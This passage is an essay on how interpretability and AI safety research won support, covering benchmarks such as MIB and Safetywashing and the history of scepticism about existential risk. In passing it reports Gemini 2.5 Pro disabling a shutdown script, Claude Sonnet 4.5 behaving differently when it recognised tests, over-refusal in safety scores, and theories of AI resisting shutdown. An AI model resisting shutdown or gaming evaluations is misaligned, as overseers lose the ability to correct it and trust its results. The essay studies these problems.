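In 2021 that community moved from images to language, where NLP researchers had been doing similar work since about 2016. One of their methods was probing, which means training a small classifier on a network's internal activity to see whether it can recover a fact, such as whether a word is a noun. Critics soon noticed that a badly designed probe could appear to find more information in random representations than in trained ones, and others designed controls to prevent this. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the safety researchers later began using their own probes and ran into many of the same problems.

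NLP researchers complained about this on social media. Jacob Andreas wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov said that one prominent paper had ignored about five years of relevant research, including better methods to compare against. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer group, traced a technique called activation patching to a 2022 paper, but two teams had used it in 2020. The technique involves copying some of a network's internal activity from one input to another and checking whether the answer changes.

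Saphra and Wiegreffe selected these examples, and Saphra had published in the older tradition herself. But they credit the newcomers with much of the field's new popularity and with finding how pairs of attention heads work together, where earlier studies had looked at heads one at a time. Many NLP researchers, in turn, did not know that the forums existed.

A researcher whose 2019 result reappeared under a new name in 2023 lost credit, but not to people chasing benchmark scores. The priority rule can reward her for being first only if later researchers know about her paper. She could reasonably feel undervalued even while her subject was growing quickly.

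The two groups have moved closer since then. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reviews mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. Its 27 authors include Saphra, Mor Geva (who worked with Mosbach on the citation study), Yoshua Bengio and a researcher at Anthropic.

### What made interpretability attractive

Much of the new support came from outside the conferences, so the rewards could improve even if reviewers didn't change their minds. Saphra and Wiegreffe bluntly explain why NLP researchers adopted the newcomers' label: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The pizza refers to student societies at elite universities, where members discuss existential risk and interpretability over meals.

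Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. Many of these funders want to reduce existential risk, so they have a reason to pay for explanations of how models work, even if the research doesn't raise benchmark scores. Researchers with these grants depend less on the approval of conventional panels that count conference papers.

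The same movement helped create a way for newcomers to enter the field. Since 2021 the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) has paired people early in their careers with experienced mentors, and Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key entry point for interpretability researchers from outside machine learning. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years. MATS also covers other kinds of safety research, so not all of these applicants wanted to study model internals. But Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, said in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability was what most excited researchers who had not yet started a doctorate. This interest gives professors a reason to offer the subject if they want to attract good students.

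Companies added jobs in interpretability. In 2024 Anthropic was advertising for researchers in the field, which it still described as small, "although growing quite quickly". In his essay the following year, Amodei wrote that understanding how models operate seemed "a task of overriding importance". He runs Anthropic, which sells these models and employs Olah, so he is not a neutral judge of the field. But a student deciding what to learn could take his essay as a sign that the jobs would last.

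Cheap experiments also helped. Training a leading model in 2025 required more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to Transformer. Studying a smaller model is far cheaper if its developer has released the parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single good graphics card. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI began releasing sparse autoencoders for every layer of one such model, Meta's Llama 3 8B. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Anyone could download EleutherAI's autoencoders instead of paying to train their own.

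Research on model internals can be cheap, but academics are still at a disadvantage to companies. Checking that a feature causes a behaviour takes further experiments, which can be expensive. Krueger says some researchers feel their work is less relevant if they can't study the most advanced models, most of which are closed to outsiders.

Some people in AI safety now think mechanistic interpretability gets too much attention. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributes the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Whether or not he is right about its value, his complaint would make little sense if the work still lacked support. The publication Transformer, which helped publicize the criticism, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, one of the main funders of AI safety.

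By 2023, interpretability had become an established and fast-growing part of NLP. The newer mechanistic work was still small, and its researchers had largely chosen to work outside peer review. Since then, safety funders, students and at least one leading company have favoured mechanistic work, but grants and jobs at Anthropic don't show whether reviewers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR favour it too.

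The new rewards may also be less secure than those for higher scores. A company that sells AI models always wants better ones, while much of the support for mechanistic interpretability depends on a few funders and companies continuing to believe that it will make AI safer. Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that these supporters might lose interest and withdraw some of their resources. Google DeepMind has since scaled back part of its work in the area.

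## Can benchmarks serve interpretability and safety?

Some safety researchers want to use the field's enthusiasm for benchmarks rather than oppose it. They argue that machine learning researchers make fast progress on almost anything that has a good metric, so people who want safer models should supply metrics for safety. A metric turns a vague worry into a definite task, which researchers can work on without sharing the worry. For example, a doctoral student who doesn't take talk of human extinction seriously may still work on stopping a model from giving advice on weapons if a good score will get her a paper.

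Tests also tend to outlast methods. Researchers have abandoned most of the image recognition techniques that came before AlexNet, but they still use ImageNet. Someone who cared about safety in 2009 could hardly have designed an algorithm that would work on today's models, but a good dataset from that time might still be useful.

The reply is that the worst dangers may be ones that nobody has measured. If researchers work on whatever has a score, they will ignore a danger until someone understands it well enough to write a test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only for known risks with examples fixed in advance, such as a list of prompts that had already got past some model's safeguards. Another 33 searched for new forms of familiar risks. Five covered problems that machine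 learning researchers had documented elsewhere, such as failure on unfamiliar data, and only two could find unforeseen risks. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and regards the counts as rough, but the imbalance is very large.

This is a good argument against relying on existing scores but a weaker one against using metrics at all. In one of the two exceptions, researchers had language models write new tests and found failures that nobody had been looking for. But no test of today's models can catch a failure that appears only in more capable ones. People have to reason about what might go wrong in those models before they can measure it, and they get little credit for that reasoning in a system that rewards scores.

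### The cost of having no score

Researchers can usually tell from an ImageNet score that their idea for a classifier is bad, but they may never learn that their explanation of a classifier is wrong, and others may spend years building on it or disproving it.

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, an old microprocessor whose design is fully understood, and got plausible accounts that missed how the chip worked. For example, when they disabled its transistors one at a time, some were necessary for one video game but not for others. A neuroscientist who saw this pattern in a brain might conclude that some cells were specific to Donkey Kong, but the transistors necessary for that game did nothing specific to it.

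Julius Adebayo and colleagues, including Moritz Hardt, found an easy way to catch some errors of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They made saliency maps of the pixels behind a trained network's decisions, then replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another. The scrambled network could no longer recognise a bird, so a map that explained how it recognised birds should have changed completely. The maps from some methods did, but those from others, such as guided backpropagation, barely changed and still showed a neat outline of the bird. Those methods were acting much like an edge detector, which picks out the outlines in a picture whatever the network has learned.

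In another test, the team trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, so it could only memorise the pictures. Some methods again gave much the same map as they did for a properly trained network. People had been using these maps as explanations because they looked right.

A method that drew meaningless patterns would still pass these checks if the patterns changed with the model's weights. Researchers can therefore use the checks to rule out some bad methods, but not to find the best of those that pass.

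### How MIB scores an explanation

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), published at ICML, introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which does rank methods. The benchmark has two public leaderboards and a private test set. Its four tasks are working out who received something in a sentence, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. Interpretability researchers had already studied the first two heavily. The team chose the other two because they were less studied, in case existing methods worked only on familiar tasks.

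On one leaderboard, entrants try to find the circuit for a task, the parts of the network and the connections between them that perform the task. Suppose a model reads "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" and correctly continues with "Anna". In a matching sentence, Anna gives the drink, so the right answer is "Tom". To test a proposed circuit, the evaluators keep its activity from the first sentence and replace all other activity in the network with activity from the second. If the circuit performs the task, the model should still answer "Anna".

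They express the result as a ratio called faithfulness:

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is the margin by which the model scores "Anna" above "Tom". *N* is the intact network, *C* is the network with only the circuit's original activity kept, and ∅ is the network with all its activity replaced. If *m* is 4 for *N*, 2 for *C* and −4 for ∅, then *f* is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75.

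An entrant could get a perfect ratio by submitting the whole network as the circuit, which would explain nothing. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculate the area between the resulting curve and the ideal value of 1:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

*C*ₖ is the circuit that uses a share *k* of the connections. A CMD of 0 is perfect, and random circuits scored about 0.7. The best method overall uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection, which is far quicker than replacing them one by one. It scored 0.04 or less on the sentence task in all four language models tested, but 0.22 on the hardest science questions.

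The benchmark also includes a network that the team trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check the answers directly. On this network, the overall winner scored 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A cruder method scored 0.78, even though it did worse on the sentence task in every model. This is weak evidence because it comes from one artificial network, but it suggests that a method can be good at preserving a model's behaviour without being the best at finding the true mechanism.

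The other leaderboard is for finding a specific concept inside a network. When people add 28 and 35, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model does this too, some part of its activity should represent the carry. An evaluator can replace just that part with activity from 41 + 52, which needs no carry. The model should then answer 53 instead of 63. An entrant's score is the share of such replacements that produce the predicted answer.

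No method did well on the carry. The best scored 65% in Llama 3.1 8B, and in Google's smaller Gemma 2 the results were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a carry variable at all, or may store it in a form that current methods can't find. The methods did better at finding the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. For Gemma 2, a method trained using the hypothesis scored 93% in its best layer, compared with 84% for individual neurons and 65% for features from sparse autoencoders.

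Across MIB's tasks, the features of sparse autoencoders were generally no better than the neurons they were meant to improve on. This was awkward for a field that had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders. The comparison is a little unfair, because people use them largely to discover concepts they hadn't thought of, and MIB tests only for concepts that someone has already named.

Researchers soon competed on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants improved on the circuit results by combining several methods, and on the concept results by using more flexible, non-linear methods. A flexible method may find a concept that simpler ones miss, but it may also make a wrong hypothesis appear to fit the network, as badly designed probes did. MIB is better protected than most tests, because entrants know exactly what a correct explanation should predict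 and the evaluators check that prediction by changing the model. These are probably the best conditions for a metric in interpretability, but they exclude questions that nobody can yet propose an answer to.

### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

In late 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Most existing methods struggle with models that reason at length or use tools. Newer models also show behaviour more worth studying, such as acting differently when they recognise a test. Finally, the team considers artificial general intelligence within two to five years likely enough to favour research that pays off by then.

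The team's account of its work on sparse autoencoders is the most useful part, because it describes researchers chasing scores within interpretability. For much of 2024 the team tried to improve how accurately a small number of features could reproduce a network's activity. The error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be or what a researcher could do with a lower one. The team learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on these features would perform better on unfamiliar data. Mostly they didn't, and the team cut back this research.

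The team now judges most projects by a "proxy task", a concrete problem on a current model that stands in for a problem expected with future models. In one example, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. This task has a definite right answer but still tests understanding.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) makes the same case for practical tests and simple methods. The team tried both on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They tested this explanation without examining the network's internals, by changing the prompt to say that shutdown took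 priority over everything else. The model then always complied.

Practical tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the change, considers this the main risk. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that does well on a test because it catches models that write "I should lie now", but misses those that deceive more carefully. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that pursuing a metric will crowd out understanding altogether. In the two-task model, this claim would mean that *k* is positive even for researchers whose job is explanation.

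A commenter on the team's post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, let alone within ten years. The team concedes that this might be true and that its members disagree about how much basic research to do. It replies that curiosity-driven work is already over-represented because researchers enjoy it. That is plausible, but the team offers no count to support it.

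As a compromise, Jack Lindsey's interpretability group at Anthropic starts from a puzzling behaviour, investigates it freely, and uses an objective task mainly as a check at the end. The check can still expose a wrong explanation, but it has less influence over which questions the group asks. This approach looks better for experienced researchers, though a newcomer could spend months on a dead end before reaching the check.

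### Is a safety score just a capability score?

A common problem in safety research is that scores improve for the wrong reason. Larger models do better on most tests, so a company can train a larger model, report higher scores on safety benchmarks and claim progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and proposes a way to identify which benchmarks allow it.

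They start with a table of models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescale each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. That combination gives each model a single capability score. For 26 chat models, it captured 70.8% of the variation in the table.

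The next step is to rank the models by capability and again by a safety benchmark, and compare the rankings. Spearman's correlation does this with the formula

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones.

Here is an invented example with five models and two capability benchmarks. When two benchmarks are positively correlated, the analysis weights them equally, so the capability score is the sum of the rescaled scores divided by √2. In the last two columns, 5 is best.

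| Model | Reading | Maths | Capability score | Rank for truthfulness | Rank for resisting misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | −2.06 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 60 | 40 | −0.50 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 70 | 30 | −0.35 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 0.85 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 90 | 70 | 2.06 | 5 | 3 |

The models rank from 1 to 5 by capability in the order shown. Only B and C swap places in the truthfulness ranking, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation with capability is 0.9. For resisting misuse, Σ*d*² is 26 and the correlation is −0.3. A company could expect to improve its score for truthfulness, but not for resisting misuse, just by building a more capable model.

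Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to capability. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | Intended to reward | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
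| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automated attacks on safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

A high correlation is a warning, but people can easily read too much into it. More capable models may really be more truthful, which would be good news. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should then work on something else, because larger models will solve that problem anyway. This is sensible if the benchmark measures truthfulness well, but the correlation can't establish that. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that assigned random scores would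 have a correlation near zero.

Scores on weapons benchmarks fall as capability rises, so Ren and colleagues say these benchmarks are not prone to safetywashing. But the scores still depend almost entirely on capability, and a model that knows nothing about biology would do very well.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by testing a single model before and after applying a safety technique. If truthfulness rises while general ability stays the same, a correlation between the two across different models doesn't undermine the result. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that people will stick to it. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, includes unambiguous questions only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind has nonetheless reported results on the comparison questions as a measure of safety, although scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capability.

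Ren and colleagues prefer to build the control into the metric. Calibration is an example. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, penalises poor calibration but also penalises low confidence. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, but the first gets a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

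### What changes when researchers test newer models

The chat models in *Safetywashing* are now old, but newer results still support the idea of a general capability score. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in leading models' benchmark scores. Scores on safety benchmarks have not varied together in the same way. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 capability and safety benchmarks and found that models ranked consistently across tests of the same capability, but not across tests of the same safety concept. The paper doesn't attribute this inconsistency to poorly constructed tests, because a single safety concept may cover several different things.

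*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) applied similar methods to benchmarks for AI agents, which can use software and take actions. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. In an exploratory analysis, resistance to hidden malicious instructions tended to be associated with higher general capability, and safety on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with lower capability. That pattern weakened when calculated differently. The study is therefore weak evidence that capable agents are more harmful, but the low correlation is a good reason not to substitute one agent benchmark for another.

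*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed 134 models and found that eight safety benchmarks measured three separate abilities. One was refusing harmful requests, and the models best at it tended to refuse harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. A company that reported only the refusal score could make an over-cautious model look safe.

Yu and colleagues found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks used a pass or fail rate as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they set the boundaries. To bring scores closer to real risk, the team proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are.

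Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so its failure rate was about seven times higher for sexual content. Sexual requests were also much more common, at 5.93% of real conversations against 0.05%. The formula gives about 11 failures per million requests for self-harm and 9,000 per million for sexual content. Yu and colleagues report about 1,200 for the latter, which doesn't follow from their own formula. Neither figure accounts for how much worse a bad answer about self-harm could be, so they also want benchmarks to include severity.

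A safety metric has the same flaw as other benchmarks when the easiest way to raise the score doesn't make the model safer. A developer can raise a TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, or a refusal score by making the model refuse more requests. A model can also score well because it recognises the test.

Google DeepMind recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Lindsey's team compared the network's activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the network's activity, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The subtraction might have changed something besides the model's awareness of the test, so researchers who use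 this method have to rule out side effects before treating the new figure as the true rate.

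## Why did researchers avoid talking about existential risk?

Until about 2022, a machine learning researcher who mentioned human extinction risked looking foolish. Safety benchmarks had an advantage then, because researchers could build them without mentioning it.

The 2021 NeurIPS call for papers listed AI safety among its topics, so any rule against the subject was unwritten. Most of the people in the field who have described such a rule were worried about the risk themselves. They saw how their colleagues reacted, but people remember insults better than polite disagreement, and those who were worried may underrate their colleagues' reasons.

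### Broken promises and science fiction

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, warned that people should expect machines to take control. Later researchers had reasons to be more careful about what they predicted. AI research went through several "AI winters", when funders withdrew because researchers had promised far more than they delivered. In an early case, the American government stopped funding research on machine translation after Pierce's committee reported in 1966.

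Krueger (2023) writes in *Facing AI extinction* that by 2012 most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as driving. Benchmarks suited these narrower ambitions because a team could report a lower error rate on ImageNet, which anyone could check, without speculating about machine minds.

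Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave a similar explanation in 2022. They thought the AI winters had made it less acceptable to talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. They compared AGI to nuclear fusion, another technology with a long history of overpromising. This stigma would also make it hard for researchers to discuss the dangers of AGI.

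Researchers were also put off by the people making the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, attracted many people to the subject through his essays and a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, popularised the example of a machine that is told to make paperclips and destroys humanity in the process. Neither was a machine learning researcher, and their subject was already familiar from films about robots. Müller and Bostrom observed in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that some people worried about such machines while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction.

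### What a panel of experts concluded in 2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, set up a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008. The panel's 25 members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the symbolism but saw few other similarities. The biologists had faced sudden advances that required urgent decisions, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress disappointing.

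Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that panel members were generally sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. One group suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The group also wanted to turn attention back to shorter-term problems.

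This comes closest to an official version of the norm, since it treats the worry as a misunderstanding by outsiders that experts should correct. But the panel's members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely it was.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. He said that within about five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear. If he is right, many of the sceptics had based their view on the evidence they had and revised it when that evidence changed.

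### The reception of Bostrom and Russell

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and drew wide press coverage. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might have goals that conflict with theirs, and that it would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its goals while off. Krueger, who was then a master's student in deep learning, recalls that nearly all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation. Some dismissed the book as "philosophy". Krueger thinks poorly of their criticisms but believes that the publicity at least forced them to discuss the subject.

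Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in 2015. According to Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He repeated the comparison the next year, and Fortune (2016) reported that he had no objection to other people forming committees on the subject, but "I don't want to be on it". AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists him as a member of an earlier such committee, the 2009 panel.

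Ng based his view partly on Baidu's translation systems, which were trained on almost all the matching English and Chinese text in the world, more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn in a very different way. In *Andrew Ng Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he added that AI was still very limited. His comparison to overpopulation on Mars was about timing, and he accepted that overpopulation there might be a serious problem in a few hundred years. But more people hear a joke than the reasoning behind it, and a student who heard only the joke would learn that the worry was silly.

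Another member of the AAAI panel, Oren Etzioni, challenged Bostrom with a survey. In MIT Technology Review (2016), he reported asking AAAI's fellows when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never", according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni took these answers as evidence that experts did not see a threat.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. Russell was among those who had chosen "more than 25 years", yet he was very worried, so a distant forecast does not necessarily mean that a researcher dismisses the risk. They also objected that Etzioni had not addressed the reasoning that made Bostrom's book influential. According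 to FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, Etzioni replied constructively and apologised.

Russell was much harder to call an outsider. He had begun speaking publicly about the problem in 2013, before Bostrom's book came out. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he complained that his colleagues had put their effort into "denial". One had argued that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. A more common reply was that people could always switch a dangerous machine off. Russell chose arguments he thought hardly deserved an answer, so his list is good evidence that researchers made bad arguments, but not good evidence that they had no better ones.

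Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* gave the subject more standing. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treated the book's existence as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about. But Krueger remembers deep learning researchers dismissing Russell, even though he wrote the standard textbook, as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the older tradition of programming with explicit rules and logic.

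### Krueger's account

Krueger started his master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, largely because he was worried about extinction. In recollections published in 2026, he says he expected to find that AI experts had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it. With a few alarming exceptions, he found that they hadn't thought about it.

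A labmate first raised the subject over drinks, asking what people thought would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would probably eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He tried to explain that such a system might want the planet's matter for its own projects, but he doesn't think he persuaded anyone.

After *Superintelligence* came out, Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, sent the research group a radio interview in which he played down existential risk from AI. Krueger replied to the whole list that he agreed more with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Bengio has since become a prominent advocate of reducing the risk.

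Krueger says that almost everyone he talked to in this period openly mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. The email thread suggests a somewhat more open atmosphere. In it, a leading professor argued at length with a master's student, and other people wrote the remaining 34 replies. Krueger wrote in the thread that the study of such risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field", which is more hopeful than his account a decade later.

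By 2016 the mockery had eased. The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described the subject in terms of practical engineering, and a leading conference had held its first workshop on AI safety. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and told him about their own work. If he asked whether they were worried, they said they mostly just thought about their research area. He felt they were treating him like a cult member whose beliefs they would rather not hear about.

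Naomi Saphra, who comes from the older tradition of language research, described much the same reaction from the academic side. She told Transformer that academics were as wary of the safety community as people are of a stranger who wants to convert them.

### Did researchers have a stake in not worrying?

Krueger thinks deep learning researchers had a particular reason to dismiss the danger. They had spent years as underdogs, and after AlexNet their methods were finally winning. Asking whether this success was a bad thing would have spoiled the celebration. Hendrycks and Woodside argue more generally that a researcher who improves the general abilities of AI has an incentive to believe that it won't cause a catastrophe. Otherwise she would have to feel guilty or change her research topic, which might require a great personal sacrifice.

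This probably influenced some people, but it can't explain the whole pattern. The AAAI panel was just as sceptical in 2009, three years before AlexNet, when few of its members had a stake in deep learning. Incentives can also bias people towards worrying about existential risk. Hendrycks and Woodside noted that people in effective altruism and related communities have an incentive to believe that the most important research happens among their friends. People whose job is to prevent a catastrophe also have a reason to think one is likely.

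Hendrycks and Woodside reported in 2022 that "safety" and "value alignment" (giving AI systems goals that match human values) were generally "toxic" words in machine learning. "Safety" was becoming more acceptable because people had begun to associate it with respectable topics such as reliability, but critics still called talk of superintelligence ungrounded or not serious. Hendrycks and Woodside partly blamed safety researchers, who they said had complained a lot and produced few good papers. They acknowledged that their account rested mainly on Hendrycks's personal experience.

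### The sceptics' reasons

Researchers who doubted the risk had a serious objection about evidence. People in machine learning had come to expect claims to be demonstrated on data, and nobody could demonstrate this one. Krueger concedes that no safe experiment can show definitively whether an AI system will kill everyone, but he considers this a poor reason to ignore the danger. People do prepare for other disasters without first causing one. However, engineers preparing for a nuclear accident can study reactors and smaller accidents, while AI researchers had very little comparable to study before language models.

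How AI would cause a catastrophe also seemed vague. The panel behind Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* found no cause for concern about an imminent threat. Nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own, and the panel did not expect anyone to do so soon. Those who were worried replied that a machine could be dangerous without malice or even consciousness. Their theory, which Häggström (2024) summarises in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, is that almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that preserves itself and acquires resources, so a sufficiently intelligent system would tend to do both. He accepts that this isn't proven the way a theorem is. The main question is whether people would build systems that pursue goals so single-mindedly, and before about 2020 there was little evidence that could settle it.

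Krueger offers another mechanism that depends more on people. He suggests that many people would switch on a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of escaping and killing everyone. If 100 people took that gamble independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A sceptic can accept the arithmetic but question the 1% figure, which nobody had measured.

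Another argument for avoiding the subject was that if superintelligence was a century away, work on controlling it would probably be wasted, because nobody could know what the machines would be like. The history of the field partly supports this, since most image recognition techniques from before AlexNet soon became obsolete. The counterargument is that a solution might take decades to find and nobody could be sure how long was left. Anyone who argues from the limits of current systems also has to recheck the argument as the systems improve, and Ng's example of poor machine translation was soon out of date.

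Finally, the warnings came from a small community whose members shared funders, friends and online forums. Transformer reports that LessWrong, the forum where many of them published, also hosted posts on transhumanism and "techno-eugenics". Krueger warned the forum's readers that some established academics saw them as people whose confidence came from ignorance. Transformer also quotes researchers who say that papers about AI systems "scheming" against their users come mostly from a small, overlapping set of authors, with a constant risk of groupthink. If ten people reach a conclusion after reading the same essays, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent judgements. The conclusion may still be true, and academics who never read the arguments were hardly in a better position to judge them.

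### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics objected to the discussion of existential risk itself. *AGI skepticism* summarises the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's argument, made in 2007 and 2009, that ethical concern is a scarce resource which people should not waste on unlikely futures. According to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2017), Ng said that hype about evil AI was covering up the much more serious problem of workers losing their jobs to software. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, a review of Russell's book in Physics Today, praised the writing but said that too many people were writing about superintelligence "rather than more pressing issues such as algorithmic injustice".

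The objection became much more common in 2023, after two open letters about the dangers of AI attracted wide publicity. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, almost any attention to it is wasted. Other critics claimed that concern about extinction leaves less room for concern about bias, privacy and misinformation, whether or not the risk is real.

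That follows only if total attention is fixed. Suppose the public gives 100 units of attention to the dangers of AI, 20 of them to extinction and 80 to present harms. If attention to extinction doubles to 40 and the total stays the same, attention to present harms falls to 60. But if publicity about extinction makes people more interested in AI generally and the total grows to 130, attention to present harms rises to 90.

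Häggström, who says his sympathies are mostly with the safety side, describes two early attempts to find out whether attention to AI safety draws attention away from AI ethics. Grunewald (2023) examined several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics and found a substantial increase over the rest of the year after the open letters, though the launch of GPT-4 that spring could have caused much of it. Friedrich (2023) ran an experiment in which people who first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of dealing with ethical problems such as bias.

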